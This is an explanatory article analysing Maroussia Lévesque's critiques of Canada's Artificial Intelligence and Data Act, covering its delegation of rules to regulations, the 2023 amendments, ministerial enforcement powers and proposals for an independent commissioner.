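# Maroussia Lévesque's critique of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

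## What was AIDA, and what has Lévesque published about it?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a Canadian bill to regulate artificial intelligence in the private sector. The federal government tabled it in June 2022, and it died in January 2025. It would have been Canada's first federal AI statute. Companies would have had to identify and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, a class the bill did not itself define. Those that failed to do so would have faced heavy fines.

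The bill drew criticism from many sides, including from Maroussia Lévesque, a Quebec lawyer who now teaches law and AI at Queen's University in Ontario. She objected to how the government made the law as much as to what was in it. She argued that the government drafted AIDA without proper consultation, and that the bill left its main rules for government to write later and gave enforcement to the minister who also promotes the AI industry. She rarely made these objections alone. She wrote one of her two main texts on the bill with a co-author and signed the other with eight people and organisations, so a reader can't credit everything in them to her alone.

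### The bill as tabled

AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. According to the bill's summary on openparliament.ca, Part 1 would have replaced the main federal law on how businesses handle personal information, and Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under the new privacy rules. Unlike AIDA, these two parts had predecessors in Bill C-11 of 2020.

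The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* is the most useful guide to the 2022 text. AIDA had 41 sections. Most of them regulated AI in the private sector, and a short second part created criminal offences. Canada's constitution leaves most business within a province to that province and gives the federal Parliament power over trade that crosses a border. AIDA therefore covered the design, development, supply and operation of AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade, along with the handling of data on human activities for those purposes.

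AIDA excluded federal government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Because this second exclusion depended on who controlled the technology, it could cover a private company's product once one of these bodies directed its use. Cabinet could add other federal or provincial departments and agencies to the list.

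AIDA defined an AI system broadly, as a technological system that works at least partly autonomously, processes data related to human activities using machine learning or another technique, and generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions (reproduced in law professor Thomasen's 2023 lecture slides).

Two further definitions set out the risks that companies had to manage. "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Damage to a community or an election counted only if a particular person suffered one of these harms. "Biased output" meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that "adversely differentiates", without justification, in relation to an individual on one or more of the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or disability. The definition excluded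 measures whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's existing disadvantage.

A hypothetical firm shows how the duties fitted together. Suppose it sells software that ranks job applicants to employers in several provinces.

- Section 7 required the firm to assess whether its software was a high-impact system, using criteria that the regulations would supply.
- If it was, section 8 required measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, for instance the risk that the software marks down older applicants.
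- Section 9 required the firm to monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked.
- Section 10 required records that described the measures in general terms and gave the reasons for the firm's answer under section 7.
- Section 11 required a plain-language description on a public website, covering the intended use of the software, the kinds of output it produced and the mitigation measures. An employer who ran the software had to publish a similar description of how it was actually using it.
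- Section 12 required the firm to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the software caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm".

Only sections 6, 7 and 10 applied to systems below the high-impact threshold, and section 6 dealt with anonymized data. A firm whose software fell below the threshold mainly had to record why. Firms above it did not need approval before putting a product on the market. The minister's powers applied afterwards, and included ordering a firm to hand over records, ordering an audit at the firm's expense, and ordering it to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could delegate these powers to an AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official chosen by the minister.

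### Statute and regulations

Nearly all of these duties applied "in accordance with the regulations", and much of Lévesque's critique concerns that phrase. A Canadian federal bill becomes law once the House of Commons and the Senate have passed it and the Governor General has given royal assent. Members debate the bill in public, committees hear witnesses, and anyone can see how each member voted.

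Regulations are also law, and breaking one can carry a penalty, but Parliament does not vote on them. The federal cabinet, formally acting as the Governor in Council, or a single minister makes them under a power granted by a statute. Governments like to put technical detail in regulations because cabinet can amend or repeal its own without a new bill. A court can strike down a regulation that goes beyond the power the statute grants.

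AIDA split the power to make regulations between cabinet and the minister. Section 36 gave cabinet the larger share, including the criteria for a high-impact system and the meaning of "material harm". Section 37 let the minister settle narrower matters, such as what records firms had to keep and when they had to publish descriptions of their systems. Section 41 let cabinet decide when any part of the Act came into force, so passage by both houses would not by itself have imposed any duties on companies.

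### Offences and fines

AIDA had two tiers of offence. The lower tier, in section 30, covered breaches of sections 6 to 12, as well as obstructing or misleading the minister or an independent auditor. A firm could defend itself by proving it had exercised due diligence to prevent the offence.

The upper tier applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. Section 38 made it an offence to possess or use personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. Section 39 made it an offence to make a system available without lawful excuse, knowing or being reckless about whether it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, if that harm or damage followed. It also prohibited making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual,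 if that loss followed.

The maximum penalties depended on whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, the more serious route, or by summary conviction. The percentages are of an organisation's gross global revenues in the financial year before its sentencing.

| Offence | Route | Maximum for an organisation | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 30 | Indictment | The greater of $10 million and 3% of revenues | A fine at the court's discretion |
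| Section 30 | Summary conviction | The greater of $5 million and 2% of revenues | $50,000 |
| Sections 38 and 39 | Indictment | The greater of $25 million and 5% of revenues | A fine at the court's discretion, five years less a day in prison, or both |
| Sections 38 and 39 | Summary conviction | The greater of $20 million and 4% of revenues | $100,000, two years less a day in prison, or both |

For a company with revenues of $1 billion, the maximum fine on indictment would have been $30 million for breaching the section 8 duty to mitigate risks and $50 million for an upper-tier offence. Section 29 also allowed for administrative monetary penalties, which do not require a criminal trial, but left cabinet to design the scheme by regulation. The bill was quite exact about the maximum fines but much less exact about what would count as a lower-tier breach. The upper-tier offences were clearer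 because sections 38 and 39 themselves described the forbidden conduct.

### From tabling to prorogation

François-Philippe Champagne introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022 as the minister responsible for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted AIDA. The bill completed second reading, the stage at which the House of Commons votes on a bill's principle, on 24 April 2023. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* records two votes that day, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The bill then went to the House's Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU).

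Champagne opened the committee's hearings on 26 September 2023 by announcing that the government was already considering changes. According to his later letter to INDU (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023), the committee demanded drafts of the changes on 28 September, received an overview on 3 October, and then agreed to wait for the text of the AIDA changes until its hearings turned to AI. A bulletin from the law firm Fasken, *Bill C-27* (2023), reported that this text arrived on 28 November.

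These amendments would have rewritten most of the duties described above. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, a section-by-section text that Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023) compiled for another law firm, lists seven classes of high-impact use, separate duties for general-purpose systems, and a rule that people must be told when they are communicating with a machine that they could mistake for a person. Companies would also have had to keep a written framework of who was responsible for what. Criticisms of the tabled bill therefore do not always apply to the minister's proposed version.

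INDU held 34 meetings on Bill C-27 as a whole, the last of them on 26 September 2024, after a summer gap of almost four months. The bill never came back to the full House. Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended every bill then pending in the House of Commons, including C-27, as McInnes Cooper explains in *The Demise Of The Artificial Intelligence And Data Act (AIDA)* (2025). In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue that a series of missed opportunities had delayed AIDA for so long that it died. A successor to the bill's privacy half was before the House in 2026, but its long title, as given by the Parliament of Canada, mentions no AI act.

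### Lévesque's work on the bill

According to her curriculum vitae, Lévesque was a policy analyst at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, in 2018 and 2019, where she drafted the department's AI foreign policy and led consultations on AI. In 2022 she researched the EU AI Act, the European Union's risk-based law on AI, for Amnesty International's technology programme. She was a doctoral researcher at Harvard Law School for most of the time AIDA was before Parliament. She received her doctorate there in 2026 and is now an assistant professor at Queen's.

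Lévesque has produced little work on AIDA itself. None of the law review articles on her CV has the bill in its title, and her work on it was short and aimed at policymakers or the public. The earliest item is a 2022 event at Concordia University in Montreal, "AIDA or Beta? Discussing Canada's New Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and Beyond". The entry lists no co-speaker and does not describe her argument. She also lists herself as an expert whom the federal government consulted that year on, among other things, the "draft AI bill". The entry does not show whether this happened before or after the bill was tabled, which matters for the later complaint that the government had consulted almost nobody outside industry.

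Lévesque first published her argument in April 2023, in an essay written with Florian Martin-Bariteau for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the essay, *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, reprints a central passage that begins, "Undefined regulation and enforcer weaknesses give far too much power to the executive." Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau argued that AIDA achieved neither of its two aims, which were to promote a responsible AI industry and to protect citizens from harmful systems. The essay criticizes the bill as tabled, since it appeared seven months before the minister's amendments.

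Her next text, the *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), responds to the amended version of AIDA and was addressed to INDU on 1 March 2024. Three organisations (OpenMedia, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group and the Privacy & Access Council of Canada) and six individuals, including Lévesque, signed it. The signatories wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from Bill C-27 and send it back for consultation and redrafting. In case the committee went ahead with the bill, they also offered detailed amendments on human rights, independent enforcement and continuing review of the law. Lévesque endorsed the package as a whole by signing it, but her signature doesn't establish which parts she drafted or cared about most.

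Her CV also lists a 2024 brief to INDU on AIDA, with a link to the research repository SSRN. The CV has no separate entry for the joint package, which was also submitted to INDU that year, so the brief may be the package under another description or a separate text of her own. It is therefore safest to take her 2024 position from the package and treat it as jointly held.

The last item is a Tech Policy Press podcast interview, "Canada's Post-Election Outlook on Tech Policy", from June 2025, five months after AIDA lapsed.

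## How much of the law was left to be written later?

In their April 2023 essay, Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau called AIDA a blank cheque for government. They argued that the bill's undefined terms implied duties for the people responsible for AI systems without specifying them. Government would fill the gaps later by regulation, a process with limited democratic oversight. Until it did, nobody would have legal certainty, so they considered AIDA an incomplete legal framework. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center reprints, they call leaving so much to government's discretion a "red flag to both businesses and Canadians".

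This argument combines two complaints that need different remedies. Regulations would resolve the first, uncertainty about what the law requires. The second is that the rules would lack democratic approval, and even complete and precise regulations would not resolve it, because Parliament would not have voted on them. A joint committee of the House and Senate reviews federal regulations and can start a process to revoke one, but it considers legality and drafting, not policy.

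Many others made one of these two complaints. The law professor Michael Geist (2023) wrote in the same month that the bill left "virtually all of the heavy lifting" to a regulation-making process that would take years. During second reading, a member of Parliament called the bill's definition of a high-impact system tautological because it relied on criteria in regulations that did not exist (openparliament.ca).

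### The 2022 text, clause by clause

Austin and colleagues print the 2022 wording alongside the later amendments, so readers can check how far the claim holds. The table covers the definitions and the seven sections that imposed duties.

| Section | What the bill itself settled | What regulations would have settled | Who would have made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (definitions) | The meaning of "harm" and most of "biased output" | Which systems were high-impact, and what could justify a biased output | Cabinet |
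| 6 (anonymized data) | That a firm needed measures for anonymizing and managing data | What the measures had to be | Cabinet |
| 7 (assessment) | That a firm had to assess whether its system was high-impact | How to do the assessment | Cabinet |
| 8 and 9 (risk) | That a firm had to identify, assess and mitigate risks, then monitor the results | What measures would be enough | Cabinet |
| 10 (records) | That records had to describe the measures and give reasons | The detail of the records, and any extra ones | Minister |
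| 11 (publication) | Three things a public description had to explain | Timing, manner and any further content | Minister |
| 12 (notification) | That a firm had to notify the minister as soon as feasible | The meaning of "material harm" and the rules for the notice | Cabinet for the meaning, minister for the notice |

All seven duties referred to regulations, though to different extents. Section 11 could have worked almost as written, since a firm would have known what to explain even if the minister had prescribed nothing further. Section 8 set a goal for firms but gave very little indication of how much effort would satisfy the law.

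The definition of a high-impact system was the largest gap, because sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 all depended on it. Section 36 provided that cabinet "may" make regulations, so cabinet was not required to set the criteria. If it had set none, no system would have qualified as high-impact, and those four sections would have applied to nobody.

The essay's complaint about scope is accurate, but the blank cheque image fits the content of the duties less well. Parliament would have decided that firms had to manage risks of individual harm and discrimination, and cabinet could not have used section 8 to make them manage the carbon emissions of their data centres, for example. Even so, cabinet would have had substantial power to say what counted as a "justification" for biased output, and so to help draw the line between lawful differentiation and discrimination.

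Two Canadian lawyers with quite different views of AI regulation both found that much of AIDA was left to be written later. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who worries about the burden on innovation, wrote in a blog post that the part of AIDA regulating the private sector left everything of substance about its scope to future regulations. He compared it to a box of puzzle pieces that can change shape, with no picture on the lid. He also asked whether members had enough detail to consider the bill properly, and pointed out that "harm" had no minimum threshold, so any amount could count. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, went through the delegated powers one by one. In *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), she attributed the bill's brevity largely to the number of important elements it left out.

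### The case for a framework law

In a companion document from ISED, the government defended its approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for a detailed statute. Gowling WLG's *Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* dates the document to 13 March 2023, a month before the essay, so it responds to the general criticism, not to Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau in particular.

According to the copy in a public archive of AI laws, AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, ISED had three reasons for putting the high-impact criteria in regulations. Regulations could identify precisely which systems needed oversight, they could be made to fit with foreign rules such as the EU AI Act, and government could update them as the technology advanced. ISED also listed what it would weigh in setting the criteria:

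- evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights, including from unintended consequences
- how severe the potential harms were, and how widely the system was used
- harms that had already happened
- whether people could realistically opt out
- the age of those affected, and imbalances in their social or economic circumstances
- whether another law already dealt with the risk

The government named four kinds of AI system that interested it: tools that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale (such as content recommendation), and systems critical to health and safety.

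The companion document reduced the uncertainty somewhat. A firm selling hiring software, for example, could guess that it would be covered. But the document only stated intentions, and a later cabinet could have ignored it without breaking any law. Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document*, called it an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms.

The timetable also weakens the argument that regulations are faster than statutes. AGORA's copy allows six months to consult on the regulations, twelve to draft them, three to consult on the drafts and three more before they came into force. The whole process would take two years after royal assent, and at the time ISED expected the law to take effect no sooner than 2025. The public would have had two chances to comment, but no vote. But statutes can be slower still. AIDA spent two and a half years in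 Parliament and never got out of committee. If every new use of AI needed a new bill, the law would quickly fall behind.

The preamble to Bill C-27 promised an "agile" framework. Scassa argues that agile regulation means helping regulators to work flexibly and learn from evidence, and that moving rules out of a statute to make them easier to change does not achieve this. She cites a World Economic Forum report on agile regulation that favours guidance, standards and codes of practice. AIDA allowed the minister to issue guidelines but made no provision for codes of practice, although the privacy part of the same bill did.

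The need to adapt is a good reason to let cabinet change a list of regulated systems, but not to keep Parliament from voting on the first version. The government in effect conceded this eight months after publishing the companion document.

### What the minister's amendments settled

The amendments of November 2023 replaced the empty definition with a schedule at the end of the Act. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be said to fall within a listed class. Champagne sent the text to INDU with a guide by ISED (2023), and wrote in the covering letter that stakeholders and parliamentarians had asked most consistently for more clarity. The seven classes were:

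1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and termination
2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority
3. the use of biometric information to identify people (except to confirm someone's identity with consent) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms
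5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that another statute already covers
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party before them
7. helping police and other peace officers to carry out their law enforcement duties

Listing the classes answered much of the complaint about scope, because members of Parliament could have debated each one and firms could have checked whether the list covered them. Cabinet could still have added, changed or deleted a class by regulation, after considering the severity of the effects, the people likely to suffer them, and whether another law dealt with them adequately. A future cabinet could therefore have removed hiring tools without a vote in Parliament. ISED compared this arrangement to the schedules in Canada's laws on dangerous goods and hazardous products.

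The amendments did much less to specify what the duties required. Under the new section 10, a company would have had to meet eight requirements before it first put a high-impact system on the market. Seven of them refer to regulations, either directly or through the section on machine learning models. The eighth is a duty to test whether the mitigation measures work, and those measures had to follow the regulations. The duties for general-purpose systems, which are designed for use in many fields, followed a similar pattern. Before release, a company would have had to assess foreseeable adverse impacts, reduce the risks, build in features for human oversight and make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise AI-generated output.

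Seven paragraphs across sections 7 to 11 are more striking because they require a company to take whatever measures the regulations prescribe. Cabinet could have used them to add obligations that appear nowhere in the Act. ISED presented this room for "flexibility and greater specificity" as a strength that would let the rules respond to new developments. These paragraphs are also the clearest evidence that the blank cheque argument, written against the 2022 text, still applied to a good part of the amended one.

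A few rules were complete as written. The new section 6, which required that people be told when they were communicating with a machine, covered every AI system and needed no regulation to take effect. Operators would also have had to stop a high-impact system once they found it had caused serious harm, and keep it stopped until better safeguards were in place.

INDU heard several views on whether a list of uses was the right way to define high impact. One witness, quoted on openparliament.ca, said the amended text was really about systems used in a high-impact context, since the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Another witness, also quoted there, preferred to measure impact by degree, and would count a system as high-impact if it seriously affected 80% of the people concerned, in contrast to one that affected barely 1% of 100,000.

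A test of degree keeps trivial tools from being regulated just because they belong to a listed field. But a test based on the share of people affected could miss the harm AIDA was meant to prevent, because discrimination usually falls on a minority. Even 1% of 100,000 people is a thousand. The amendments took a middle course by using classes to decide which systems were covered and risk to decide how much effort was required. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot said Parliament should not leave unlisted systems completely unregulated, because the output of one system can feed into others.

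Despite the greater clarity, Sookman (2024) still advised Canada to wait and follow its larger trading partners, naming the United States and the United Kingdom. After the bill died, Stevenson and da Mota took a related position in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, where they put coordinating existing rules ahead of making new ones. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau agreed with Sookman about what was wrong with the 2022 text, but they objected to it partly because it protected people too weakly.

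### One hiring tool under three texts

To illustrate the differences, suppose the firm from the previous section sells software that ranks job applicants and gives older ones lower scores because it learned from a company's past hiring decisions. This example is not Lévesque's.

Under the 2022 text, the firm's lawyers could not have been sure whether the software was high-impact, though the companion document strongly suggested it was. If so, the firm would have had to mitigate the risk of biased output, including bias based on age, which is a prohibited ground of discrimination. The firm might have argued that the software was really measuring recent experience, and that this justified the difference. The success of that argument could have depended on a cabinet regulation about justification. The companion document offered only an analogy from lending, in which a lender may use income,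 despite its correlation with race and gender, because it is relevant to credit, provided the system does not treat it as a stand-in for either.

Under the amended text, recruitment is in class 1, which answers the first question. The firm would have had to assess the tool's likely effects before selling it, test its safeguards and write a manual for employers. Each employer would have had to have people oversee the tool and give users a way to report on its performance. Regulations would still have set the standard for a proper assessment, and cabinet would have kept its power over "justification".

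Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lists recruitment tools. Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as software that ranks applicants normally does. The Act itself sets requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, including a check of the training data for bias. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. The European Commission can change the list, much as Canada's cabinet could have changed AIDA's schedule, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the change, a power that AIDA did not give Canada's Parliament.

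The EU AI Act's high-risk duties are easier to see because they are written into the statute, but they have been postponed, so the firm would not have to comply in Europe yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

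### Who grades the homework?

Lévesque compared AIDA with the EU law in a June 2025 interview with Lima-Strong (2025), this time speaking only for herself. In *Canada's Post-Election Outlook On Tech Policy*, she agreed that the two were similar but argued that AIDA was "perhaps even more diluted". She thought the EU law was too lenient because companies "often grade their own homework" when they implement it, and said the first version of the Canadian bill had the same fault. She hoped that any new bill would require robust, independent third-party verification "at the very least".

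The first part of this is right about the 2022 text. A comparison read out in the House in March 2023 and recorded on openparliament.ca had already called AIDA "far less prescriptive than the EU AI Act". The European proposal also banned some uses of AI, as the Library of Parliament noted in its summary of Bill C-27. AIDA had no list of banned uses, only the offences in sections 38 and 39. The minister's amendments brought the two laws closer, with a similar list of uses and more detailed duties, but added no bans.

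Her remark about homework, including the word "often", fits the EU Act's rules on conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before it goes on sale. The provider does this check itself for hiring tools and every other use listed in Annex III except biometrics. It reviews its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has followed recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body.

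Under AIDA as tabled, a firm would have decided for itself whether its system was high-impact and chosen its own safeguards, and nobody would have had to confirm either decision before the system went on sale. The minister could have required an audit only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and even then could have let the firm conduct it.

The amended bill complicates her account because it required outside assessment for some systems but not others. High-impact systems, including hiring tools, still needed no outside check before release. For general-purpose systems, paragraph 7(1)(i) required a qualified third party to assess whether the company had met its obligations. The EU Act does not require that for general-purpose models, so the amended AIDA would have been stricter on this point. Extending the paragraph to high-impact systems would have achieved much of what Lévesque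 asked for in 2025, although the assessors' qualifications would still have been left to regulations.

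## Who would have enforced the law?

As tabled, AIDA gave nearly every enforcement power to the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry. The minister could demand records, order audits and shutdowns, require changes after an audit and, under section 18, order a company to publish information about how it was meeting its duties. Under sections 27 and 28, the minister could publicise a contravention, or warn people about a dangerous system without the company's consent, if the notice contained no confidential business information.

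The minister would also have decided whether there was a separate regulator, since section 33 said only that the minister "may" designate an ISED official as commissioner, to "assist the Minister". The minister could delegate any power except making regulations, but a minister can normally take back a delegated power.

The same minister was responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Balsillie and the other signatories of the joint package called this "an obvious risk of conflict of interest". For example, if the minister had just announced public funding for an AI company, shutting down its main product would have meant admitting an embarrassing mistake.

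### "Judge, jury and executioner"

Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau had put the objection more bluntly in their 2023 essay, writing that the minister would be "the de facto judge, jury and executioner" as well as the author of the rules. The Berkman Klein Center reprints the passage.

They thought companies should worry about this too, arguing that businesses need regulators "insulated from the political whims of the government of the day", while the public needs regulators with enough resources, independence and expert staff. A company might expect gentler treatment from an industry minister than from an independent watchdog, but it can't plan around treatment that might end with the next cabinet shuffle. A small firm would also have had reason to fear a minister who favoured one of its larger competitors.

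"Executioner" is a fair description of the minister's power to issue orders. The minister could have issued an order without a court's permission, then filed it in the Federal Court for enforcement. A company could have asked the same court to review the order, but judges in such cases usually ask whether a decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made it themselves.

The description "judge and jury" is inaccurate for the offences, because the heavy fines and prison terms in sections 30, 38 and 39 all required a prosecution. Federal prosecutors, who do not answer to the industry minister, would normally have decided whether to proceed, and a court would have decided guilt and sentence.

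Section 29 of AIDA made a person liable to an administrative monetary penalty if "found under the regulations" to have committed a violation, but did not say who would make that finding. Cabinet could have given the job to people designated by the minister or to someone more independent. AIDA had no equivalent of the penalty tribunal in the privacy half of Bill C-27.

The essay's phrase overstates the minister's role in punishment, though "de facto" softens it a little. The orders may still have mattered more to companies than the fines, because losing a main product can easily cost more than 3% of revenues.

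### What the commissioner gained in 2023

In the guide to the minister's amendments, ISED acknowledged that many stakeholders thought AIDA gave the minister too many powers, and that some saw a conflict between enforcement and the department's economic priorities. In response, the amendments directly gave the commissioner the power to investigate.

The commissioner could have ordered a company to hand over its written accountability framework, and recommended corrections. If a company said its software was not high-impact, the commissioner could have demanded its reasoning and replied in writing with reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. But an audit would have required reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules or was likely to. During the audit, the commissioner could have entered business premises, searched computers, copied data and tested the AI system.

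Under section 15.1, the most important safeguard, the minister could ask for an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse and explain why in writing if there were no reasonable grounds. This would have protected companies from politically motivated audits. But the minister kept the power to order remedies, so the section would not have protected the public if the minister declined to act on a damning audit.

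The amendments would have widened the minister's powers. The shutdown power in section 17 would have covered general-purpose systems as well as high-impact ones. Under the new section 16, the minister could also have ordered a company to withdraw an AI system if satisfied that nothing could bring the company into compliance.

The commissioner would also have remained an ISED official chosen by the minister. The new annual report on enforcement would have been published on a public website, but no one would have had to present it to Parliament. Under section 33(4), the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers if the minister designated no commissioner, so a minister could have undone much of the new arrangement by leaving the post empty.

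### An officer of Parliament instead

Balsillie and colleagues called the lack of an independent oversight body "perhaps the most glaring shortcoming" of AIDA's regulatory framework and said the amendments had failed to fix it. They proposed making the commissioner an officer of Parliament, and based their wording closely on the sections of the Privacy Act that set up the Privacy Commissioner's office.

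Cabinet would have appointed the commissioner, but only after consulting party leaders in both Houses and winning a vote in each. The commissioner would have served a renewable seven-year term, and cabinet could have ended it early only for cause and at the request of both Houses. If the post fell vacant, cabinet could have appointed a replacement for up to six months, so the minister could no longer have stepped in. The commissioner would have earned a Federal Court judge's salary, reported to Parliament every year, and been able to send it special reports on urgent matters.

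The table compares who would have held the main powers under each version.

| Power | Bill as tabled (2022) | Minister's amendments (2023) | Joint package (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the commissioner | Minister | Minister | Cabinet, with the approval of both Houses |
| Auditing a company (s. 15) | Minister | Commissioner | Commissioner, who could rely on a public complaint |
| Ordering remedies (s. 16) | Minister | Minister | Minister (no change proposed) |
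| Ordering a shutdown (s. 17) | Minister | Minister | Minister or commissioner |
| Ordering a company to publish information (s. 18) | Minister | Minister | Commissioner |
| Publicising contraventions and dangers (ss. 27 and 28) | Minister | Minister | Commissioner |
| Finding violations that lead to penalties (s. 29) | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Commissioner |

The package would have left the minister with more enforcement power than its headings suggest. One heading places enforcement under the commissioner, "not the Industry Minister", but the proposed section 17 reads "Minister or Commissioner". Letting either official stop a dangerous system may be safer than relying on one. But it leaves the conflict of interest partly in place, because the minister could still have ordered a shutdown for political reasons. The minister could no longer have protected a company by doing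 nothing, at least where the harm was imminent, because the commissioner could have acted instead. In less urgent cases, only the minister could have ordered remedies under section 16, unless the minister delegated that power.

The change to section 29 raises a different problem, because the same commissioner would have audited companies, decided whether they had committed violations, and chosen other people to help run the penalty scheme. An officer of Parliament would have had no industry to promote, but an investigator who also decides the case may still be reluctant to admit that the investigation was mistaken. A tribunal like the one in the privacy half of the bill would have handled this better.

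Individuals could also have filed written complaints, which the minister's version did not provide for, and the commissioner could have used a complaint as grounds for an audit. The commissioner would not have had to investigate or even reply. Still, the right to complain would have helped someone like a rejected job applicant who suspects that software marked them down for their age but cannot see how it works.

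Some of the drafting looks hasty. The package set a maximum fine of $1,000 for obstructing the commissioner, a limit apparently carried over from the Privacy Act. Under section 30 of the tabled bill, by contrast, a company convicted of obstructing the minister would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its revenues. One amendment also required the annual report to summarise the advice of a committee that another amendment abolished.

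### Other critics, and the case for ISED

The Dais, a policy institute, had reached a similar view several months before the package, after holding a roundtable of more than 30 people with a McGill University research centre. Its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) distinguishes three ways of appointing a federal regulator. Parliament approves some, such as the Auditor General. Cabinet appoints others, such as the Commissioner of Competition, and a minister alone approves the rest. AIDA used the third method. The Dais preferred approval by Parliament but would have accepted appointment by cabinet.

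The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people were involved in both. Andrew Clement, Brenda McPhail and Christelle Tessono, who was then at the Dais, attended the roundtable and later signed the package.

The Dais also objected that a company could audit itself or hire its own auditor, and cited research showing that audits are worse when the audited company picks and pays the auditor. The joint package kept both options, although in 2025 Lévesque called for independent third-party verification.

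The journalist Erica Ifill told meeting 101 of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the commissioner could not enforce AIDA independently because the role's powers depended on the minister's discretion. This was true of the tabled bill but only partly true of the amended one. Jennifer Quaid, a competition law scholar who supported passing AIDA, said at the same meeting that one commissioner could not do the job alone. She suggested an agency like the Competition Bureau, which combines enforcement with public education and policy work and has its own specialist staff. The bureau is part of ISED, but its head has statutory powers of investigation, and a separate tribunal or court decides contested cases. Its structure shows that a regulator can be in the same department as industrial policy staff without taking instructions from the minister on individual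 cases.

The government had an argument for keeping the regulator in ISED. According to the Dais, ISED said that AI was changing so fast that the people making policy and those administering the law needed to work closely together. Inspectors learn which rules companies misunderstand or evade, and policy staff need to hear about it quickly. ISED also planned a centre of expertise structurally separate from its other work. Regulation by a department is not unusual in Canada. Health Canada, for example, assesses medical devices before they go on sale, although its minister is not responsible for expanding the device industry.

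More recently, in the debate over privacy law, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault argues in *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* that the strongest reason for making a regulator an officer of Parliament is that it may have to investigate the government. It adds that the Privacy Commissioner is the only such officer with direct oversight of the private sector. AIDA excluded federal institutions, so on this view its commissioner had less need to be an officer of Parliament. But the joint package would have applied AIDA to commercial AI used by the military and the intelligence agencies, and a commissioner inspecting those systems would have needed protection from ministers.

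ISED's case for close cooperation is a reasonable argument for sharing staff and information, but not for letting the minister decide whether a particular company must withdraw its product.

### The AI minister and the Digital Safety Commission

By June 2025 Canada had its first minister of artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. In her interview with Lima-Strong, Lévesque said the new ministry was "probably in reaction to the backlash" against AI rules that had come from a department focused on industry and innovation, though she cited no official explanation. She called the ministry a "blank slate" and hoped it would give weight to rights and the environment. Vass Bednar, another guest, thought Prime Minister Mark Carney was presenting AI mainly as economic development. Solomon's full title gives Bednar's view some support, because it includes responsibility for the federal economic development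 agency for southern Ontario, according to The Canadian Press' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* (2026).

In September 2026 Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose billions of dollars in fines (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). The regulator was the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, which the government had proposed that June in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. A second bill, C-36, would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and put it in charge of private-sector privacy. Bill C-34 was still before the House heritage committee in early December (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

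The Commission would have stronger powers than AIDA's commissioner. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the Commission could summon witnesses, hold hearings, enter premises with a warrant and issue compliance orders that the Federal Court could enforce. It could also impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The public could send it submissions about a chatbot's harmful behaviour.

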